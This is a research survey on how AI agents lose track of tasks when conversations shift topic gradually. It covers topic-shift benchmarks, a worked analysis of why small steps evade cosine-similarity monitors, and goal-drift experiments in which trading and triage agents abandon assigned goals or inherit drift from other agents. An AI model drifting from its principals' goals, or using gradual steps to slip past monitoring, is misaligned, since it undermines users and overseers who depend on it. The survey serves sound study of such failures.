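Bonnie had to remember her request, while a model can reread the entire conversation before each reply, unless the software has shortened it. But old instructions can still affect a model's answer even when the current ones are in the conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same final task in two forms, either complete in one message or spread over a conversation in which the user changed some of the requirements. The models produced fully correct answers significantly less often in the second form. In another test, on 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of replaced or withdrawn requirements increased. On a further test, the average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when a system listed the active requirements before answering.

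An agent that works from text also can't hear intonation, such as the wide pitch range that often came with a new topic in Riou's recordings. If the transcript has no timings, the agent also misses silences like the ones that made Bonnie expect a refusal. In this respect, an agent is more like Schmidt's readers or the students exchanging messages than like people on the telephone.

People can also decline to develop a topic. Skip often answered Carrie with just "Yes", and a topic tends to die out after a few such replies. Users generally expect an agent to reply usefully to every message, so a passing remark can easily become a new topic. The Denver agent could have answered the question about cheaper hotels in one line and gone back to the receipts.

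Expecting an immediate reply can also cause trouble when the user is the one who returns to an earlier topic. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied people using an agent that started conversations about their daily plans. Some of them spread a thought over several messages, and the agent asked something else before the last one arrived. Their replies looked out of place after the latest question, but they answered an earlier one that was still open.

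## Can language models recognise a gradual change of topic?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model a conversation up to some turn and asking whether that turn changes the topic. *TIAGE* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the task. In the retrospective version, the model receives the new turn and everything before it, as an agent does when it has just received a message. In the predictive version, the model receives only the earlier turns and judges whether the next one will change the topic.

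Many studies use a related task, topic segmentation, in which a program receives the whole transcript and divides it into topics. But an agent deciding whether to pay for a hotel room has only the turns so far.

### Earlier datasets

Xie and colleagues used 500 typed chats in which people got to know each other. Two annotators labeled each of 7,861 turns. The researchers encouraged them to consider the two turns before and after each one, to help them spot slow transitions. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.479. When the researchers treated one annotator's labels as correct, the other's scored an F1 of 0.644.

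A small language model trained on these labels scored 0.682 in the retrospective version, while a similar model scored 0.220 in the predictive one. Another detector flagged any turn whose embedding had a low cosine similarity to the conversation before it. It caught only 20% of the topic changes, so most new topics were not very different from the old ones by that measure.

*Topic Shift Detection in Chinese Dialogues* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) sorted the turns of 1,308 Chinese conversations into five types. Comments, answers and moves to a sub-topic continue the topic, while "relevant but different" topics and complete changes count as shifts. The annotators found 3,106 "relevant but different" shifts and 2,439 complete changes. The paper's classifier often missed the "relevant but different" shifts, but it had to predict them without seeing the turn in question, so its errors are little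 evidence of how well models recognise a shift.

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Def-DTS*. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort each turn of the TIAGE chats into the same five types before deciding whether the topic had changed. It scored an F1 of 0.699 and missed 105 of 315 shifts, even though it could use up to three later turns. It had classified 47 of the missed shifts as sub-topics, 35 as comments and 23 as answers. Stepwise transitions are made of such turns. In the Denver conversation, for example, the agent moved the talk to April while answering a question about cheaper hotels.

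The same method scored 0.979 on DialSeg711, a dataset made by joining unrelated conversations. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CobSeg*, found a similar gap with a small trained model, which scored 0.984 on DialSeg711 and 0.544 on TIAGE. Gradual changes may be harder to recognise than abrupt ones, but the gap could also come from other differences between the datasets. The correct boundaries in DialSeg711 are the places where the researchers joined two conversations, while those in TIAGE come from human judgements that often conflict. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, placed the right number of boundaries at random in the TIAGE chats and still scored 0.664, counting any boundary within one turn of a real one as correct. TIAGE also doesn't record which changes were gradual, and neither does the telephone data from Soni and colleagues. They note that topic changes differ in how closely they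 connect with the earlier talk, but they gave all of them one label.

*MP2D* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing connected changes. It generated question-and-answer conversations by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people and things. One conversation moves from the French actor Lekain to his student Larive, also an actor. GPT-3.5 judged 72% of turns correctly. GPT-4 judged only 25% correctly because it treated small changes within a topic as new topics.

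The researchers also trained small models to divide whole conversations into topics. A model trained on conversations with randomly chosen topics found every boundary in 38.5% of the linked conversations, compared with 90.8% for the same model trained on linked topics. Training on abrupt changes didn't fully prepare the model for connected ones, though part of the difference may be because the same procedure produced both the linked training data and the test. Each topic change in these conversations also takes only one linking exchange, whereas Lesley and her mother needed a chain of them to get from hail to early rising.

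### Ten models and a sudden change

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on sudden changes of topic in *Beyond Continuity*. They joined the opening turns of one conversation to those of another. They called the first user message after the join a pivot and the other user messages, which continue the current topic, refinements. In one condition nothing signals the join, while in the other the pivot begins with a cue phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note".

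The conversations came from TopiOCQA, which contains factual questions with answers based on Wikipedia, and MSC, which contains small talk between people playing characters. The researchers made 625 joined conversations from TopiOCQA and 330 from MSC. At each user message after the first, each model had to write a short answer, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages relevant to it. The models received no examples and no training for the task.

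The researchers calculated F1 on pivots from the labels. They used the lists to calculate a second measure, the over-carry rate. Since nothing before the join is relevant to the pivot, the correct list there is empty, and

over-carry rate = (pivots where the model listed at least one earlier message) / (all pivots).

A lower rate is better. The first figure in each table cell is for joins with no signal, and the second is for joins with a cue phrase.

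| Model | TopiOCQA: F1 on pivots | TopiOCQA: over-carry rate | MSC: F1 on pivots | MSC: over-carry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 → 0.591 | 0.781 → 0.837 | 0.634 → 0.652 | 0.957 → 0.929 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 → 0.699 | 0.882 → 0.877 | 0.548 → 0.774 | 0.945 → 0.927 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.214 → 0.216 | 0.756 → 0.655 | 0.295 → 0.299 | 0.991 → 0.994 |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 → 0.385 | 0.002 → 0.003 | 0.486 → 0.503 | 0.248 → 0.224 |
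| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 → 0.645 | 0.446 → 0.426 | 0.812 → 0.839 | 1.000 → 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 → 0.708 | 0.002 → 0.000 | 0.618 → 0.635 | 0.036 → 0.015 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.373 → 0.408 | 0.029 → 0.011 | 0.497 → 0.535 | 0.203 → 0.094 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 → 0.945 | 0.006 → 0.001 | 0.703 → 0.717 | 0.109 → 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.713 → 0.725 | 0.048 → 0.024 |
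| o3 | 0.973 → 0.977 | 0.003 → 0.000 | 0.763 → 0.861 | 0.309 → 0.176 |

The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three of them did very well on TopiOCQA, where OpenAI's o3 scored 0.973. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.373, well below GPT-4o, so reasoning alone was not enough. On MSC, o3 scored only 0.763, perhaps because two stretches of small talk can sound much alike, while a new topic in TopiOCQA usually brings new names and events.

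Adding a cue phrase raised F1 in all 20 comparisons, but by more than 0.05 in only three. Llama made two of these larger gains, one on each collection, including a rise from 0.548 to 0.774 on MSC, and o3 made the third, rising from 0.763 to 0.861 on MSC. The small gains elsewhere are surprising, because some of the phrases, such as "new topic", state that the topic is changing. One reason may be that a cue at the pivot doesn't prevent false alarms at other turns. Sinha and colleagues describe Phi-4 as slow to label a message as a pivot, but its score of 0.731 on TopiOCQA's refinements is too low for missed pivots to explain, so it must have labeled many refinements as pivots.

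o3 made different errors on MSC. Its score of 0.965 on refinements allows very few false alarms, so it must mostly have missed pivots. If it raised no false alarms, its F1 scores would mean that it caught about 62% of the pivots without a cue and 76% with one. Even a strong reasoning model therefore missed a sizeable share of changes that had no link to the earlier conversation.

In a third condition, the researchers placed the pivot anywhere from the 2nd to the 20th user message, using only TopiOCQA. F1 fell for most models as the pivot came later, quickly for the models without reasoning and more slowly for the others. Some of this fall may come from how F1 is calculated. If a model catches every pivot but wrongly flags one refinement in 20, it will raise 0.9 false alarms on average over the 18 scored refinements before a pivot at the 20th message. Its F1 then drops to about 0.69, although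 it is no worse at recognising pivots. This can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers also report that GPT-4o caught a smaller share of the later pivots.

Both main conditions use disjunctive transitions, one unmarked and one marked. They leave out stepwise transitions, which make up the other half of the four-cell table of topic changes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they left out "soft" pivots, in which a user introduces a new aim but stays on the same subject. The employee's remark about next month's trip in the Denver conversation is a soft pivot.

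People often move to a different but connected topic when they use AI assistants. *OnePred* (2026) calls this an "associated shift" and reports that this category and one other together made up over 40% of the transitions in two collections of multi-turn conversations.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

A model can label a pivot correctly and still treat the old conversation as relevant. On MSC without a cue, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.812, which requires catching at least 68% of the pivots, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every pivot. When Gemma received a cue on TopiOCQA, its labels improved but its over-carry rate rose. On MSC, GPT-4o had a modest F1 of 0.618 but an over-carry rate of only 0.036.

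The lists show what a model identifies as relevant, which may differ from what it uses. Sinha and colleagues did not check whether old material affected the answers. Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers were further from the reference answers at turns where the topic changed. The answers improved when a separate detector signalled the change to the model, so recognising a change can help a model respond to it.

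An empty list is not always correct for an agent with a task. If the employee asks about the weather in Denver halfway through the expense report, the earlier request is irrelevant to the answer but still determines what the agent should do next. An agent that discarded everything whenever the topic changed would have a perfect over-carry rate but would forget the report. Task anchoring requires the agent to keep the task while dropping the old topic, and a test built from unrelated conversations cannot measure whether it does both.

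### Newer models

In *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 1,800 transcripts of meetings and videos. In their method, the model first quotes phrases that open a new topic and puts boundaries there. It divides the transcript by content only if the phrases are too few or unreliable. The F1 scores, averaged over six collections, were 0.550 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.557 for Gemini. A boundary counted as correct if it was within two sentences of the right place.

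Most of the method's success came from the phrases. The researchers measured how often a program wrongly puts two sentences a set distance apart in the same topic or wrongly separates them. Gemini's error was 0.177 with the full method, 0.197 with phrases alone and 0.306 with content alone. This method would therefore probably find stepwise transitions harder to detect. The models also had the whole transcript, including everything said after each change.

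*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.6, respond when a user's requirements change over several turns. Accuracy fell by 5.55 percentage points when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and by 8.06 when the user proposed one and rejected it. Clarification that did not change the task lowered accuracy by 4.43 points on its own, so the rejected proposal accounts for the other 3.63. Discussing a change can therefore interfere with a task even when the user rejects it. The effect varied, and GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks in every multi-turn condition.

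*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% of its single-turn level when users revised or replaced what they wanted. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 did worse on more complex sequences of changes, which ranged from two changes in three turns to six in seven. These tests measure whether a model acts on a new requirement, but they do not show whether it would notice that a series of connected remarks had led it away from an old one.

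### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared gradual and abrupt changes of topic while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment could use the Denver case. Every conversation would begin with the request for the March expense report and end with the same message, such as "The Alder Hotel looks good for my Denver trip, April 14 to 16." The last message should make sense on its own, unlike "the second one looks good", which only an agent that had just listed some hotels could understand.

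The number of steps between the two messages would then vary. In one version, the user would jump from the receipts to the April trip. In others, two or six connected turns would lead there. All versions should have the same total length, because otherwise the effect of small steps would be mixed with the effect of a longer conversation. The abrupt version would therefore need extra turns about receipts before the jump.

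Each version would also have two forms, one with a signal such as "by the way" and one without. In the gradual versions, the signal would go in the first turn that moves away from the expense report. A transition with a signal is not strictly stepwise, but including it would show whether one early signal is enough for a model to recognise the change of topic when the later steps are small.

People should check that the gradual versions seem gradual. *OTTers* (2021), a collection of sentences written to lead from one topic to another, offers a way to do this. People compared its transitions with those in an older collection for 49 pairs of topics that occurred in both, and judged the *OTTers* transition less abrupt in 44 cases.

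To measure recognition, the researchers would ask at each turn whether the topic had just changed and whether the conversation was still serving the original request. If the topic changed gradually, a model could reasonably answer that no single turn had changed it, and still recognise by the end that the conversation was no longer about the expense report. The questions could remind the agent of its task, so the researchers should ask them in a separate copy of the conversation.

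The original copy would show what the agent does after the last message, such as booking the room, asking whether the user wants a booking, or going back to the receipts. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) provides a suitable baseline for measuring the effect on the report, because it compares a model's performance after a history from a different task with its performance after a history from the same task. If agents finished the report correctly in 80% of conversations that stayed on receipts and in 60% of those that moved to hotels, the relative loss would be 25%.

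In half of the conversations, the first message would also authorise the agent to book the April trip. Booking the room would be correct in those conversations, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring everything except the report.

If agents recognised fewer topic changes when a shift took more steps, with conversation length held constant, that would be direct evidence that gradual shifts are harder to notice. If the difference disappeared when the user said "by the way", the lack of an explicit signal would be the more likely cause. Agents might also recognise that they had moved on from the report and still book the room without permission, in which case better recognition would not be enough to stop them.

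## Why can many small steps pass checks that one large step would fail?

If a program monitors a conversation by comparing each turn only with the one before it, the conversation can pass every check and still end up far from where it started, because small changes between turns can add up. If the program compares turns by cosine similarity, we can calculate how far the conversation can drift.

Let the similarity between adjacent turns always be 0.9. The angle with a cosine of 0.9 is about 25.8 degrees, so if each turn is an arrow, it points 25.8 degrees away from the previous one. If every step goes the same way, the angles add up, and after *n* steps the similarity to the starting task is

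cos(*n* × 25.8°).

If each turn's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the previous one, similarity to the first can fall to 0.62 after two steps, 0.22 after three and −0.23 after four. Steps of this size can't reduce it any faster, because the angle between the first and last embeddings is never larger than the sum of the angles between consecutive ones.

Real conversations rarely move in a straight line, so suppose instead that each step goes in an independent direction. Write *v*₀ for the arrow of the starting task and *v*ₙ for the arrow after *n* steps, all of length 1. The next arrow is then

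*v*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9 *v*ₙ + 0.436 *u*ₙ,

where *u*ₙ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to *v*ₙ, and 0.436 is the square root of 1 − 0.9², which keeps the total length at 1. Multiplying both sides by *v*₀ gives the similarity to the starting task:

*v*₀ · *v*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9 (*v*₀ · *v*ₙ) + 0.436 (*v*₀ · *u*ₙ).

If *u*ₙ is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to *v*ₙ, the last term is zero on average. The expected similarity is therefore multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it is 0.9ⁿ after *n* steps. It is 0.53 after six steps, 0.48 after seven and 0.35 after ten.

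An alarm set to sound when the similarity between adjacent turns falls below 0.7 will never sound in either case. An alarm set to sound when similarity to the task falls below 0.5 will sound at step three if the steps all go in the same direction, and at about step seven if they are independent. If the user had covered three steps in the same direction in a single jump, the similarity between adjacent turns would have been 0.22, and both alarms would have sounded immediately.

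### Choosing what to compare

A stricter threshold for adjacent turns would not solve the problem. An alarm that sounds when cosine similarity falls below 0.95 would catch steps with a similarity of 0.9, but it would also sound throughout a conversation about receipts if its turns differed by as much. A looser threshold of 0.7 allows steps of up to 45.6 degrees, and two of these can produce a vector at right angles to the first.

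Comparing each turn with the task has a different drawback, because it would also flag a harmless digression such as the question about the weather in Denver. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between simulated characters, partly avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same questions. It puts questions about concerns, emotions and motives to each character before the conversation and again during it, then measures the cosine distance between the new answers and the original ones. A program could similarly prompt an agent to state its task at intervals, although a correct answer wouldn't guarantee that the agent was acting on it.

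The figure of 0.9 is only illustrative, and real embeddings are noisier. A short reply such as "yes" may have low similarity to everything around it. Many embedding models also give even unrelated passages a positive score, so a value like −0.23 would be unusual. Conversations also return to earlier topics. An alarm could add up small changes over many turns, but it would still need a way to distinguish a temporary digression from a lasting change of topic.

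An agent that judges each message mainly against the last few turns could accept a series of small steps in the same way. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models lose track of a task, and only some depend on the size of the steps.

### Continuing the text and copying its patterns

Language models learn to predict the next token in text before further training turns them into assistants. One account of drift is that the model is still writing a plausible continuation. Once a transcript has moved on to hotels, more talk about hotels is a likely continuation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. Such a character would not reliably bring the conversation back to the receipts.

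In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy fell over later turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that this further drop comes from training to predict text, because a record full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation.

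The best objection to this account is that, in the same paper, models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, although they too were first trained to predict text. Further training can evidently override the tendency. The account is also too flexible to be very informative, because a transcript in which a good assistant returns to the receipts is also plausible text.

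A narrower account is that agents copy patterns of behaviour already in the prompt. Arike and colleagues tested this in a stock-trading simulation in which agents pursued a temporary goal before returning to their original one. They replaced everything the agents had written during the temporary phase, and all the tool results, with random strings. The more of these nonsense replies the history contained, the more the agents drifted afterwards. But most of the correlations with the agents' original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense also can't place trades, which counts as drift in this test. The result therefore shows that agents may copy a useless format, which is different from copying a plausible but mistaken goal.

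Swapping the agents' records came closer to testing that. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more reliable agent. When Claude continued GPT-4o mini's record, it sometimes invested against its goal, which it never did when continuing its own. Most of the individual differences were again not significant. Similarly, in *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer agents adopted drift from the records of weaker agents.

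### Weaker attention to early instructions

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, a task of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would receive a share of

*P* / (*P* + *t*).

A request of 50 tokens would get 5% of the attention after 950 more tokens and 0.5% after 9,950, even though it would still be in the prompt.

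Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that this kind of attention decay makes chatbots stop following their instructions. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and had begun to follow the other copy's. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention on the instruction stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped between turns. If the model had attended equally to every token, the share would have fallen steadily with each new one. The researchers acknowledged that they had shown only that drift and attention decay occur together. Forcing the model to attend more to its instruction helped it comply but lowered its score on a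 general knowledge test.

These are old models, and later work has used a more direct method. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text, then measured how much the models' internal states still differed. Any remaining difference came from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to the length of the shared text raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7. Each doubling of that length reduced the difference by a little over a third.

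Xiang then increased the attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution. In the last layer measured in one model, the exponent went from −0.65 to −0.25, so the difference faded much more slowly. An equally strong boost to a different stretch of text changed it only to −0.53. This is causal evidence, which the 2024 study lacked. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to what a model retains, because some tokens receive a lot of attention but carry no information about the prompt.

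A fading internal trace doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost its task. Xiang's models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the text after the prompts came from unrelated Wikipedia articles, so the prompt was of little use. In a test of behaviour, a small chat model had to keep answering in French for eight turns while the user wrote in English. It did so in 78% of 32 conversations without a boost, and in 84% to 91% with one. The sample is too small to show that the boost helped.

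The text a model writes can also preserve part of its instructions. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could usually still identify the prompt's language from their text after 512 tokens, but not the prompt's details. Recent messages about receipts may similarly help an agent keep to a task about receipts, and that help would end once the messages are about hotels. If so, a change of topic would make the agent more likely to lose its task than the same amount of text on the original topic.

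Other evidence also suggests that length isn't the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a token, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off and that reminders reduced it, whereas a steadily shrinking share of attention might suggest that drift would keep growing.

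### Reliance on recent turns

A model may also rely mostly on the latest exchange, which often contains all the context it needs. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between people and chatbots and judged that 36.4% of users' messages could stand on their own. Models given only the previous exchange and the new message often answered as well as models given the whole conversation. Relying on recent turns would therefore do little harm in ordinary chat, even if it made an agent lose track of a task from twenty turns earlier.

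*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence that models do this. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of three models that separates their usual assistant character from other characters. In simulated conversations, the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The paper concludes that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. These figures don't show whether also using the previous position would have improved the prediction. The latest message also depends on the earlier conversation, as the paper acknowledges, and the direction measures changes of character rather than changes of task.

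Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, found little sign of a simple preference for recent material. They took conversations where a model had done worse than when it got the whole task in one message, replaced one of its replies with "Acknowledged" and let it continue from there. The effect on the final score had almost no relation to how far that reply was from the user's last message (correlation −0.005), so changing an early reply could matter as much as changing a late one. But the experiment changed only the model's replies, so it doesn't show how well models use an early instruction from the user.

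### The agent's own replies as precedent

An agent might treat what it has already said as a guide to what to do next. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for code that analysed data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code into the new code, where it caused a bug. The researchers had another model look for such errors in 729 responses by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 14.3% of the responses. The most common error was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

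To test whether length caused the errors, the researchers took the 96 flagged responses in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the new responses was flagged. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the errors, although some might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its original history. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) adds that models stick to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it is misleading as when it is sound.

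A model's earlier replies don't seem to be mostly a bad influence, since removing them helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Li, Li and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. Replacing all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. On tasks graded pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

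The effects could be so mixed because the same history can contain both useful work and misleading precedents. The Denver agent needs its earlier work on the receipts to finish the report, but its history also contains its remark about free rooms in April. Removing everything would lose both. Choosing which replies to remove would also be hard. In one model that Li, Li and colleagues examined internally, the amount of attention on a reply did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal made no difference.

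### Which accounts predict that gradual shifts are worse?

The accounts lead to different predictions about three versions of the Denver conversation, which are the same length and end with the same message about a hotel in April. In the late jump, the user discusses receipts until that final message. In the slow shift, the user moves from the receipts to the hotel through connected turns. In the early jump, the user switches abruptly to April hotels near the beginning and stays on that subject. The table shows how the slow shift should compare with the other two. These predictions are inferences from the accounts, and none of the experiments tested them.

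| Proposed cause | Slow shift compared with the late jump | Slow shift compared with the early jump |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuation of the text | Probably worse | About the same |
| Imitation of patterns in the prompt | Worse | About the same |
| Weaker attention to early instructions | The same | The same |
| Reliance on recent turns | Worse, and harder to notice | Harder to notice, but similar by the end |
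| The agent's own replies as precedent | Worse | Somewhat worse |

In its simple form, attention decay predicts only that performance is worse in long conversations, because the share of attention depends on the number of tokens, not their subject. Imitation depends on how many examples of off-task behaviour the prompt contains. The slow shift has more examples than the late jump, but the early jump has at least as many as the slow shift. The same reasoning applies to plausible continuation, although that account is too vague to give a firm prediction.

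An agent that relies on recent turns works much like the alarm on similarity between adjacent turns. It could detect either jump as it happened but might miss the slow shift altogether. Even if it detected the early jump, it could still lose the task, because several turns later the recent turns would all be about hotels.

The clearest reason small steps might matter in themselves is precedent. An agent that has discussed only receipts has no precedent for booking a hotel, so it might question a sudden request to book one or fail to adapt to it. When the topic shifts slowly, the agent first looks up a price, then suggests alternatives, then checks dates, and each reply makes the next seem like a continuation of work it is already doing.

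Connected text may also weaken an early instruction faster, based on one of Xiang's results. The deeper layers of the trained models retained more of the prompt when it was followed by Wikipedia sentences in random order than when it was followed by coherent text. In the last layer measured in the largest Pythia model, the exponents for a one-word difference between prompts were −0.48 with shuffled sentences and −0.60 with coherent text. At those rates, a 64-fold increase in text would leave about 14% and 8% of the difference, respectively. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to, but did not test this. Shuffled sentences also differ from a conversation with a single abrupt change because they change direction constantly.

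An experiment that compared only the slow shift with the late jump could find a large difference without showing that small steps caused it, because the agent in the slow shift would also have spent more turns talking about hotels. Including the early jump would help separate the two explanations.

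## How much do agents drift from their task in experiments?

In 2025, Arike and colleagues ran the first systematic test of goal drift. They had agents manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm, Apex Capital, and pushed them towards a goal that conflicted with their original one. Other researchers have since reused the simulation, and some have tested coding agents, research assistants and conversations in which nobody pushes the agent. The amount of drift depends heavily on the model, the wording of its goal and the kind of pressure.

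### A stock trader under pressure

The agent's goal, set in its system prompt, is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, which represents three months, the agent receives new prices and trades stocks. The two goals favour different stocks, so its purchases show which goal it is following. It also reads news about more successful competitors, emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and technical questions on unrelated subjects. Once it starts to drift, it also reads articles that praise its new direction. This pressure lasts for the whole simulation but does not build up gradually.

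The drift score compares each run with one that had no pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs with different stocks and messages.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell significantly in every case when the researchers added a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal.

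In a harder test, which always used the stronger prompt, the agent had to pursue profit for a long period until the fund reached a certain size, then abruptly return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly in simulations of more than 100,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it kept only a few that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of pursuing profit, even with no opposing messages. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at no longer buying them.

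The researchers asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the runs that combined the temporary goal with opposing messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs, so its purchases were not just a clumsy attempt to cut emissions.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In March 2026, *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with extended reasoning and one without. The stock-trading experiments used 10 seeds, the numbers that determine which stocks and messages appear in a run. Drift at step *t* was

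*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *B*ₜ,

where *S*ₜ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the goal, *M*ₜ is the amount in stocks that work against it, and *B*ₜ is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and one that invests nothing scores 0.5. The score by Arike and colleagues adds up investments over the run, whereas this one describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

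Every model except GPT-4o mini showed zero or very near zero drift over 30 steps of sustained pressure. The prompt was even more explicit than the stronger prompt in the earlier study, so the result applies to agents with very clear instructions.

The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the other models continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In the Denver case, the equivalent would be a new agent that takes over at turn 8, reads that its predecessor was completing two bookings, and pays for them. Because all the models continued the same run, some of the effect may come from that run's peculiarities.

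Models had the most trouble recovering when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the stocks they had inherited, although their instructions applied to the whole budget.

In another experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions, without sending a message about the change. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so with reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B. Both had kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure. An agent can therefore appear to stick to its task because it repeats what it has been doing, and this repetition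 can also make it miss a valid change of task.

Models' resistance to drift was only weakly linked to whether they followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message. The researchers tested whether models that resist drift simply give the system prompt more authority than other messages, by putting a user message with the opposite goal directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models and standard Claude mostly obeyed the user, although they had resisted the emails and news. One reason for the weak link may be that a direct order, unlike an unhappy email, requires the model to decide whose instruction counts.

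The researchers also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, there are four pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that can be in the wrong order. If the agent puts one uninsured patient first and the other last, two of the four pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

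Most of the newer models drifted little over 45 steps of sustained pressure with 5 seeds, except standard Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude. When models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than rebuilding a portfolio. But the score counts any move towards treating the sickest patients first as drift, even though an agent might do this because it objects to its instructions.

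### When the model's values favour the other goal

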